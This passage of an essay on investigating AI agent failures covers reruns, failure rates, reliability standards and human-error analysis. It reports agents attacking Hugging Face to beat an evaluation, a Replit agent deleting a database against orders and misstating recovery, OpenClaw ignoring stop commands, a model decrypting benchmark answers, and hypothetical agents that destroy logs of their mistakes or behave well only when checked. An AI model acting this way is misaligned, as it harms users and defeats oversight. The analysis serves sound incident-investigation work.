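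The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger. According to OpenAI, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. But agents working on unsolved tasks may also run longer, which gives them more time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to use the board. Since OpenAI set the effort levels itself, that comparison is closer to an experiment, provided OpenAI did not assign more effort to the harder tasks.

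OpenAI also searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the internal model. During that run, the model probed its surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often. In some cases it received a reward for this, which would have reinforced the behavior. This is a plausible general cause of the attack, but OpenAI does not report retraining the model without those rewards.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the production harness and instructions could cut the attack rate to less than 1% of the rate under lighter research instructions. OpenAI doesn't name the models it tested.

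It also gave recorded runs from the incident to the model that reviews risky actions in its coding product. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Like a cut-point replay, this test shows how a guard responds to a recorded action, but not what the agent would have tried next. That is a serious gap here, because these agents had spent days looking for ways around obstacles.

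### Hundreds of agents, one incident

Engineers rerun a failed agent partly to find out whether the failure was a fluke. In this case, they can partly answer that from the record. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. The agents had many different tasks and each made its own decisions, yet they converged on the same behavior rather than acting erratically. An engineer who could put one of them back in the same position should expect it to join again.

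Other parts of the record also suggest that the behavior would recur. The agent that started the main board on July 8 did not know that other agents had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two days before that, OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the messages on a still older board. The switch in effect reran the situation by accident, and agents began leaving messages again. However, OpenAI reports that the internal model had been in training while an earlier board existed, so it may have learned the habit there.

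The 90% is not a failure rate for independent runs, because the agents read the same board. Hundreds of them switched to the attack after one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another posted a copy of the method. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Without the first discovery, perhaps none of them would have attacked. Hundreds of agents took part, but in only one attack, so nobody can calculate from it how often such attacks would happen.

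The figure also applies only to agents that were already on the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. An engineer who reran one agent alone would probably see no attack, even with the same model and an impossible task. To recreate the conditions, she would need many agents running at once, a server they could all write to, and a realistic imitation of Hugging Face.

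### Replit and OpenClaw

Most incidents are far smaller and get much less scrutiny. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The Register reported that the agent deleted his production database, although he had told it not to make changes without permission. It then told him the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded.

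The deletion was observed, but the public explanation of it came largely from the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate development databases from production databases. Like the independent turntable sensor on the Therac-25, this separation protects against the harm regardless of its cause. The published accounts don't describe anyone restoring the project to its earlier state and rerunning the agent.

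In February 2026, TechCrunch reported that Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, had lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. She had asked it to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without approval and kept going when she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Yue had used the agent on a small test inbox without trouble. She thought her real inbox was so large that the harness had to shorten the context, and that this removed her instruction to wait. TechCrunch could not independently verify what had happened.

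Yue's explanation is an inference, but it would be easy to test. An engineer could fill a test account with enough messages to force the harness to shorten the context, then run the task many times with the instruction kept and many times with it removed. The published accounts don't describe such a test. If Yue was right, her small test inbox could not have revealed the fault, because it never filled the context.

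### Asking the agent why it did it

After the Replit deletion, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. When Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. Neither reply is a record of what happened when the agent acted, though both read like confessions.

Each reply is new output, another draw from $p(a \mid h)$, where $h$ now includes the deletion, the user's complaint and the question. When it replies, an ordinary agent does not retrieve the calculation that produced the deletion. The model can describe its earlier steps correctly if they are still in the context, but an investigator can read those steps too.

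If the instruction had disappeared from OpenClaw's context before the deletions, the agent did not knowingly disobey it. Yue's question then put the instruction back into the context, and admitting to breaking it was a natural continuation. The Replit agent's claim about the backup was confident and wrong, but Lemkin found out only because he could test it. He had no similar way to test its claim about panic.

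An investigator can at least check how stable such an explanation is. She could ask the question 50 times, each time in a fresh copy of the context as it stood before the question was first asked. If the model gives panic as the cause 30 times and a misread instruction 20 times, any single answer is very weak evidence. Even if it gives panic all 50 times, that explanation could be wrong, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

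Reasoning that the agent recorded before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward. The earlier reasoning was in the context when the model chose the action, so it could have influenced that choice, and an investigator can test its influence by resampling. METR relied on this kind of reasoning to study motives. Such reasoning may still be incomplete or misleading, but the agent wrote it before anyone asked it to explain its actions.

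### What investigators need

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) group the possible causes of an incident into three kinds: system factors, such as the model's training; contextual factors, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. They recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools an agent used, and give these to investigators on request. Investigators may also need access to the system itself.

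In Yue's case, an activity log that included the context before and after the harness shortened it could show, without a rerun, whether the instruction was still there when the agent began deleting emails. If it was missing, the system documentation would show how the harness chooses what to keep. The tool information would show whether the email service could have required confirmation for a bulk deletion. But someone would have to run the agent again to find out whether it would have waited if the instruction had stayed in the context.

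METR asked for this kind of access in July 2026, before it published its findings on the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. METR wants those researchers to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior.

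For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see whether the behavior changes. This would test OpenAI's explanation that rewards in training had encouraged the agents to probe their surroundings. But retraining a large model is expensive, and METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

At OpenAI, METR's investigators eventually got nearly all the relevant transcripts and could question staff. They did not get to run the main model, and their investigation did not cover its training. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just helped attack another company, but it kept the weights in restricted storage, so a controlled experiment might still be possible.

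### European rules on logs and investigations

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these recommendations legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and their providers and the organizations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it without delay and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

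The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027. For high-risk systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the duties apply from August 2, 2028.

The rule on alterations matters for agents because a developer's natural response to a deletion is to change the agent's instructions, which can take minutes for a hosted product. Once the developer overwrites the old instructions, an investigator who reruns the agent is testing a different system. If the developer keeps an exact copy of the old version, they can protect users at once and still leave something to investigate.

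The logging rule may not produce enough detail for a replay. The Act describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates, but does not explicitly require them to include every prompt, model output and tool result. A provider could therefore have a log that shows when an agent deleted a folder but not what the model had read beforehand.

Since August 2025, separate EU rules have required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, these providers should also analyze the root cause, including the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed.

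The Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may barely apply to an internal research model like the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

### When the model recognizes the rerun

An investigator who has the model, the logs and a copy of the environment may still get a misleading result, because the model may recognize that it is in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

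*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an example from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that a model has to answer by searching the web. Claude Opus 4.6 had not been told that it was being evaluated, but on two questions it came to suspect that the question was from a test, worked out which test, and found and decrypted the answers.

A copy of a damaged system can contain similar clues that it is a test. A test inbox may have invented names and no new mail, and a restored database may have no customers using it. Suppose the disk agent recognizes half of its reruns as tests and never deletes the project folder in those. If it would delete the folder in 4% of real runs, the investigator will measure about 2%. The measured rate can also be too high, if the agent takes more risks because it believes nothing is real.

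The investigator can search the recorded reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare failure rates between runs with and without them. This will miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Resampling from just before the failure helps more, because the model gets the same input as in the real run, so nothing in that input can reveal the rerun. The model may still recognize the rerun later if a simulated tool returns a result that looks artificial.

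In a reproduction of the attack on Hugging Face, it would matter less if the agents recognized that they were being tested, because the original agents already knew they were in an evaluation and much of what they did was an attempt to beat its scorer. But a new group might also notice that the Hugging Face servers were imitations, and an agent that attacks a company it knows is fake has not shown that it would attack a real one.

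## A different kind of failure, or only one harder to study

An engineer needs more runs and fuller records to study an agent's failures than to debug an ordinary program. But ordinary bugs can be hard to find too. GE's team needed eight weeks to find the FirstEnergy alarm bug, which was an ordinary coding error. Agent failures are different in kind only if what counts as a fault, a cause or a repair is different, and not just harder to find.

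An engineer with no practical limits could run an agent a million times for free, keep a complete record of every run, and control the model's weights and the server. With the same powers over their own systems, GE's team would have found the race condition in an afternoon, and AECL would have found the faulty check soon after the first accident in Tyler. If the disk agent's failure still doesn't fit the ordinary notions of fault, cause and repair when this engineer studies it, it is a different kind of failure.

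### Bugs or rates

People who build agents disagree about whether nondeterministic failures are a different kind of failure or only harder to study. In *The Postmortem With No Root Cause* (tianpan.co), Tian Pan describes an agent that told a customer her refund was approved when it wasn't. When the engineers run it again from the same record, it gives the right answer nine times out of ten. Pan thinks a team that reports "we fixed the bug" is lying about a system that has "no bugs in the classical sense — only rates". He would have the team report instead that it cut the probability of a false approval from, say, 4% to 0.3% when the account record is ambiguous.

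DBOS takes the opposite view in *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)*, calling misbehaving agents "primarily an observability and reproducibility problem". The company, which sells software for saving an agent's progress, recommends restoring the state just before the bad step, applying a fix, continuing from there, and repeating until the problem is gone.

Besides a rate, Pan's example gives three conditions that made the false approval likely: the account record was ambiguous, the instructions never said that the agent had no authority to approve refunds, and the tool that checks eligibility returned its answer before the tool that checks authorization. An engineer can inspect and change all three, and could call any of them a fault under Avižienis and colleagues' definition.

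DBOS's procedure has a different weakness. One success after a fix may be luck, as with any rerun, so the engineer has to continue from the saved state many times before and after the fix.

### Locating the fault

The argument that agents have no fault to find starts from the definition of a fault as something in the artefact that leads to failures. On this argument, nothing in the artefact can be the fault in the disk example, because the artefact was the same in all 100 runs and 96 of them succeeded.

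If this were right, FirstEnergy's alarm software would have had no fault either, because the same code had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. A fault can be present without causing a failure, just as glass is fragile even when nobody drops it. The model is likewise disposed to choose the project folder in this context, even in the runs where it chooses the cache. On this view, that disposition is the fault, as the coding error is in a Mandelbug, and it was present in all 100 runs.

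That objection defeats the argument as stated, but there is a better version. A programmer who reads FirstEnergy's code can see that two processes write to the same data without protection, and she can call that a mistake even if the system never fails. The model's disposition has no such description independent of the failures themselves. Saying that the agent deletes the folder in 4% of runs because it has a 4% disposition to do so only restates how often it does so.

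The engineer with no limits could get further, because something in the weights must produce the disposition. Suppose she traces it to a general preference for removing whatever nobody has used lately. That preference is correct when a user asks the agent to archive old files, so training it away would make the agent worse at archiving. The preference is a mistake only in some situations, whereas the missing quotation marks in the cleanup script are a mistake on every machine, even where they do no harm.

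Ordinary programs can have this problem too. A script that deletes the least recently opened folder may contain no coding error, only a rule that is bad for some disks. The programmer can easily replace the rule because it sits in one place and does one job. With enough retraining and testing, the unlimited engineer could probably change the model in a similar way, so most of the difference is in how much work the fix takes.

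### Chance by design

The failures in Tyler and Ohio looked random until investigators found the hidden condition behind them. An agent's sampler is supposed to draw at random, so knowing the draw in run 37 doesn't lead an engineer to a fault. The failure rate therefore seems to be a property of the agent rather than a measure of what the investigator doesn't know.

But the numbers are only pseudo-random. With a fixed seed and batch-invariant kernels, run 37 would fail every time, so the randomness can be turned off. In tianpan.co's *From a Bug to a Behavior Rate*, Pan claims that no commercial service runs models this way and that doing so would reduce throughput by roughly 60%. He offers no evidence for the first claim, and LMSYS measured a smaller slowdown. Even a large slowdown would be only a practical obstacle to reproducing the failure.

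Removing an agent's randomness lets an engineer repeat a run exactly, but the repeat doesn't show where else the agent will fail. Even a deterministic agent can be unstable, meaning that a small change in its input can greatly change its behavior.

This difficulty is serious, but programmers have always faced it. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, point out that digital systems behave in discrete steps, so a program that works in one context may fail in a very similar one. For example, a program that handles ten customers correctly may crash on nine, whereas a bridge that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine.

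One discovery explains less when the agent is nondeterministic. Hager's discovery about fast typing explained both the Tyler accidents and why the machine would injure other patients. But an engineer can know the exact single-case cause of the deletion in run 37 and have learned nothing about the general cause.

Engineers can also attribute a failure to chance too soon. In another of Pan's examples, an agent promised a refund in seven hours when the company's policy was seven days. The engineer runs the same request 100 times and gets "seven days" 98 times, "by end of day" twice, and "seven hours" never. Pan concludes that she has correctly measured a low-probability output. But 100 runs without the failure are compatible with any failure rate up to about 3%, and equally with a missing condition, such as a document the agent retrieved that day that has since been corrected. Pan himself advises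 teams to log the version of the search index. Until the engineer has ruled out such conditions, what looks like chance may be a cause she hasn't identified.

### Random and systematic failures

Repairing a fault ordinarily means stopping the failure it causes, but changing an agent's instructions or weights only shifts probabilities. On this argument, failure is "a rate, not a switch", as Pan puts it, and nobody ever repairs an agent.

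This leaves out guards in the harness, which can block a particular action completely. For changes to the model or its instructions, the obvious objection is that engineers have long managed hardware by its failure rate without treating its failures as mysterious.

IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, divides failures into two classes. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, quotes its definitions. A random hardware failure occurs "at a random time" because a part has degraded, as when the contacts in a relay corrode. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or something similar can eliminate it. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, from the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives the example of a systematic failure caused by using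 a 3-volt capacitor where the circuit needed a 5-volt one.

Engineers set numerical targets for dangerous failures. For a safety function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard's lowest level allows an average failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the highest requires less than 1 in 10,000. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committee decided to count only random failures in these calculations, because it thought a design change could permanently fix systematic ones.

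The disk agent fits neither class well. The standard uses *random* narrowly, for failures that the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems* sums up as "your kit breaks", and nothing in the disk agent has broken. The standard treats every other failure as systematic, so the deletions count as systematic. But they have no deterministic relation to a cause unless the cause includes the random draw.

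### Why deterministic software has a failure rate

Ordinary software fits the systematic class better, but it also fails at a rate. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the word "systematic" describes only how a fault produces a failure. If a program fails once on some combination of input, internal state and timing, it will always fail on that combination until someone removes the fault. But nobody knows which inputs will come next or which ones will cause a failure, since an engineer who knew would fix the fault. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* makes the same point about the standard, that even a deterministic program fails at random if its inputs arrive at random.

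*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a program as starting with a limited number of faults, which users meet "in a purely unpredictable fashion". Each fault causes failures at its own rate. Testers tend to meet the frequent ones first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In tests of a command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from about 289 to 1,054 units of running time, but total testing time had to increase almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

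Even in ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini note, a fix may change nothing or introduce a new fault. Some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation*, a bug fix creates a new item, whereas repair in reliability engineering usually means putting an existing item back into working order. By the same reasoning, an agent with new instructions is a new agent, so its operator can't simply add its runs to the old ones.

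Some safety engineers still object to giving design faults a probability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe respected colleagues who think nobody can estimate such numbers and that asking for them encourages self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. The standards don't settle the matter. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 classes software failures as systematic but recommends probabilistic testing of software.

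The comparison with software still leaves out one thing. For an ordinary program, the failure rate is

$$\theta = \sum_x w_x f(x)$$

where $w_x$ is again the share of runs in situation $x$ (which here includes the program's internal state and timing), and $f(x)$ is 1 if the program fails there and 0 if it doesn't. A good bug fix turns some of the 1s into 0s. For an agent, $p_x$ takes the place of $f(x)$ and can have any value from 0 to 1. A new instruction may lower it from 0.04 to 0.01 in one situation and raise it in another, without reaching 0 anywhere.

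This does change what a repair is, but the change depends on how the model is served. With deterministic serving, every $p_x$ becomes 0 or 1, as in a program. Even then, the engineer can't list the situations that her new instruction has changed, whereas a programmer who corrects the cleanup script can.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguish evidence that a program fails less often than some limit from evidence that it contains no faults. The second kind may be attainable for a short, simple program. A model that samples from its full vocabulary, by contrast, always has some chance of writing the deletion command, because the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero. A chance of 1 in a trillion would be too small to worry about, but an engineer who wants to prove that a folder is safe has to reason about the harness, which can refuse the command, rather than the model.

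### Why copies of one model fail together

Engineers make unreliable hardware safer by adding backup parts. If each of two relays fails once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. This works for worn contacts, which rarely give out at the same moment, but not for a bad design, because a systematic failure mode is, in Analog Devices' words, "a weakness in all products of a particular type".

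Programmers have tried to get the same benefit by having separate teams write several versions of a program. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence of some gain over a single version. But experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed in 1993 found a much smaller gain than independent failures would give. One reason is that separate teams make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never spoke.

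Copies of one model aren't even separate versions, since they have the same weights and so the same weaknesses. Suppose a company has two copies of the disk agent choose a folder separately, and the harness deletes a folder only if both choose it. The chance that both choose the project folder is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_x w_x\, p_x^2 = \bar p^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p_x)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average failure rate and $\mathrm{Var}(p_x)$ measures how much the rate varies from one situation to another. The formula assumes that the two random draws are independent. The value of the second copy depends on where the 4% comes from.

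| Source of the 4% average | One copy fails | Both copies fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every disk has a 4% risk | 4% | 0.16% |
| One disk in 10 has a 40% risk | 4% | 1.6% |
| One disk in 25 fails every time | 4% | 4% |

The second copy is as good as a spare relay in the first case and useless in the last. Making the agents deterministic pushes the company toward the last case, because identical copies with identical inputs make identical choices.

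The formula also assumes that the copies don't influence each other. If the second copy reads the first one's remark that nobody has opened the project folder for weeks, it may be more likely to agree. The agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another through their message board. A company could use a model from another developer for the second check, but experience with separately written programs suggests that the two models would still tend to fail on the same hard cases.

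### Agents as fallible operators

Agent failures might belong with human error rather than with machine faults. Like a plant operator, an agent receives instructions in words, chooses its own actions and sometimes chooses badly. An operator who receives the same written instructions every day usually follows them correctly and occasionally doesn't. Investigators then ask how often people make that mistake and what about the job makes it likely, instead of looking for a broken part as they would in a machine.

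Engineers already have a method for this. Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann completed in 1983, gives analysts numbers for human mistakes. In the 1980 draft, available from the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the basic measure is the human error probability:

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{\text{number of errors of a given type}}{\text{number of opportunities for the error}}$$

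The disk agent's 4 deletions in 100 runs are the same kind of figure. Swain and Guttmann give wide bounds for their estimates, such as 0.002 to 0.02 for an estimate of 0.01. The bounds cover differences between people and conditions as well as the analysts' own uncertainty. They admit that most of the numbers in the draft are extrapolations or judgments, because few people had counted errors in nuclear plants.

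They also sort errors by pattern. Someone who measures a pipe many times gets results that scatter around an average, and a result outside the permitted range is a random error. If the measuring device is badly calibrated, all the results shift in one direction, which makes the error systematic. (IEC 61508 uses "random" and "systematic" differently.) A skilled marksman's occasional wild shot is a sporadic error. The patterns can combine. In one of their examples, a technician deliberately sets an alarm slightly high to avoid needless shutdowns, and ordinary variation in his work sometimes puts the setting past the safe limit. If the disk agent leans toward folders that look abandoned, its failures could arise similarly.

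Swain and Guttmann mainly advise looking at the situation before blaming the person. When maintenance workers skip a written procedure, it is usually because the procedure is badly written. When skilled people make sporadic errors, telling them to be more careful is usually pointless. Both remarks apply fairly well to agents. Adding "be careful" to the disk agent's instructions may achieve less than removing the last-opened times from the folder listing.

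The comparison does not hold for experiments. No investigator could return the operator in Tyler to the moment before she corrected the prescription, with no memory of what followed, and watch her do it a thousand times. If she repeated the task, she would be more tired or more practiced each time. An engineer can rerun an agent from almost the same state by resampling from the recorded context, and can also change one sentence in that context and leave the rest alone. This makes questions such as "Would it have happened without the remark?" much easier to answer for an agent than for a person. The state is only almost the same because restoring it requires the original model and a faithful copy of the environment.

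A defender of the comparison can answer that better experiments don't change what the failure is, or that the best remedy may be a better-designed task. Both points are fair, but neither makes agent failures a new kind. Swain and Guttmann wanted analysts to study human errors as objectively as they would study any other component operating outside its limits, and their numbers go into the same risk calculations as those for pumps and valves. If agents resemble operators, engineers can already include agent failures in those calculations.

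The comparison can also mislead a company about supervision. Swain and Guttmann observe that every operator is different, so a colleague may well catch a mistake the first person missed. A second copy of the same agent offers much less protection.

### When failures become rarer

Suppose a better model deletes the project folder in 1 run out of 10,000. That doesn't strengthen the argument that weights that usually succeed can't contain a fault, because FirstEnergy's faulty software had an even better record. But an engineer can hardly verify a repair by counting failures at that rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a system has run for a given time without failing, and there is no other evidence, we should expect only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. On that basis, 10,000 clean runs would give about even odds of 10,000 more.

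British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s dealt with this by capping the reliability that designers could claim for any safety-critical software at one failure per 10,000 demands. Designers who needed more safety had to add separate protection. A company whose agent could do serious harm is in a similar position, however good the model becomes.

Rarity also makes it harder to tell whether a failure came from the agent's own randomness or from a hidden condition. If 10,000 customers each run the agent once and one of them loses a folder, the agent may have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting a folder on any disk, or that customer's disk may contain something that makes it fail every time. One rerun on a faithful copy of the disk would nearly settle the question, because a second deletion has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the first explanation and is certain under the second. A rerun can therefore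 be strong evidence about the kind of failure even when it is weak evidence about whether the customer's report is true.

For sporadic human errors, Swain and Guttmann recommend collecting data from many operators and looking for conditions the errors share. A provider whose agent completes millions of runs a week could do this far better than any power plant, if it learns of the failures.

### When failures are consistent and deliberate

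A more capable agent might instead fail rarely, but always under the same condition. Suppose the disk agent deletes the project folder whenever the folder contains a log of the agent's own earlier mistakes, and reports each time that it was freeing space. The deletion can be called deliberate in a limited sense if the agent uses it as a means to some result and tries another method when the first is blocked, whether or not the agent has experiences.

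Most of the argument from chance no longer applies. The same weights no longer succeed in that context, and random draws change the wording of the agent's reasoning but not the outcome. The failure recurs on the first rerun, like a Bohrbug, and an engineer can find the trigger by removing files until the agent stops making the deletions. She still can't point to a faulty part of the weights, so that difficulty comes from how people make models, not from randomness.

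Repair is less straightforward, however. If the engineer blocks the deletion command, her test will pass, but the agent might overwrite the log or move the folder to a directory that the machine clears overnight. Adding the missing quotation marks to the cleanup script, by contrast, won't lead it to delete `/home/ann` some other way. A repair normally removes a way for the system to fail, but if the agent is pursuing a result, blocking one method may only lead it to use another. Even with unlimited runs, the engineer would have to work out what the agent is trying to achieve, which she wouldn't need to do for a race condition.

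This is the best candidate among all of these for a difference in kind, and it has nothing to do with nondeterminism.

Human reliability analysis covers only part of this. Swain and Guttmann include intentional errors, such as an operator ignoring a procedure because he thinks his own way is better. They exclude malevolent behavior, since their numbers describe people trying to do the right thing. *The Human Contribution*, a book on how people cause and prevent accidents, similarly separates sabotage from ordinary rule-breaking, where people intend to break the rule but not to cause the harm that sometimes follows. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem closer to the rule-breakers, because they were trying to pass their evaluation, though the break-in itself was deliberate.

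An error probability estimated from past runs predicts sabotage poorly, because a saboteur acts when he expects to succeed. It would also predict poorly for an agent that behaves well whenever it expects someone to check. If a deliberate failure does show up in tests, the engineer can block the agent's first route and resample 100 times from just before the deletion. If the agent clears the cache in nearly all of those runs, it probably had only a bad habit. If it keeps finding other ways to destroy the log, forbidding more commands won't be enough, and she has to deal with what it is trying to do.
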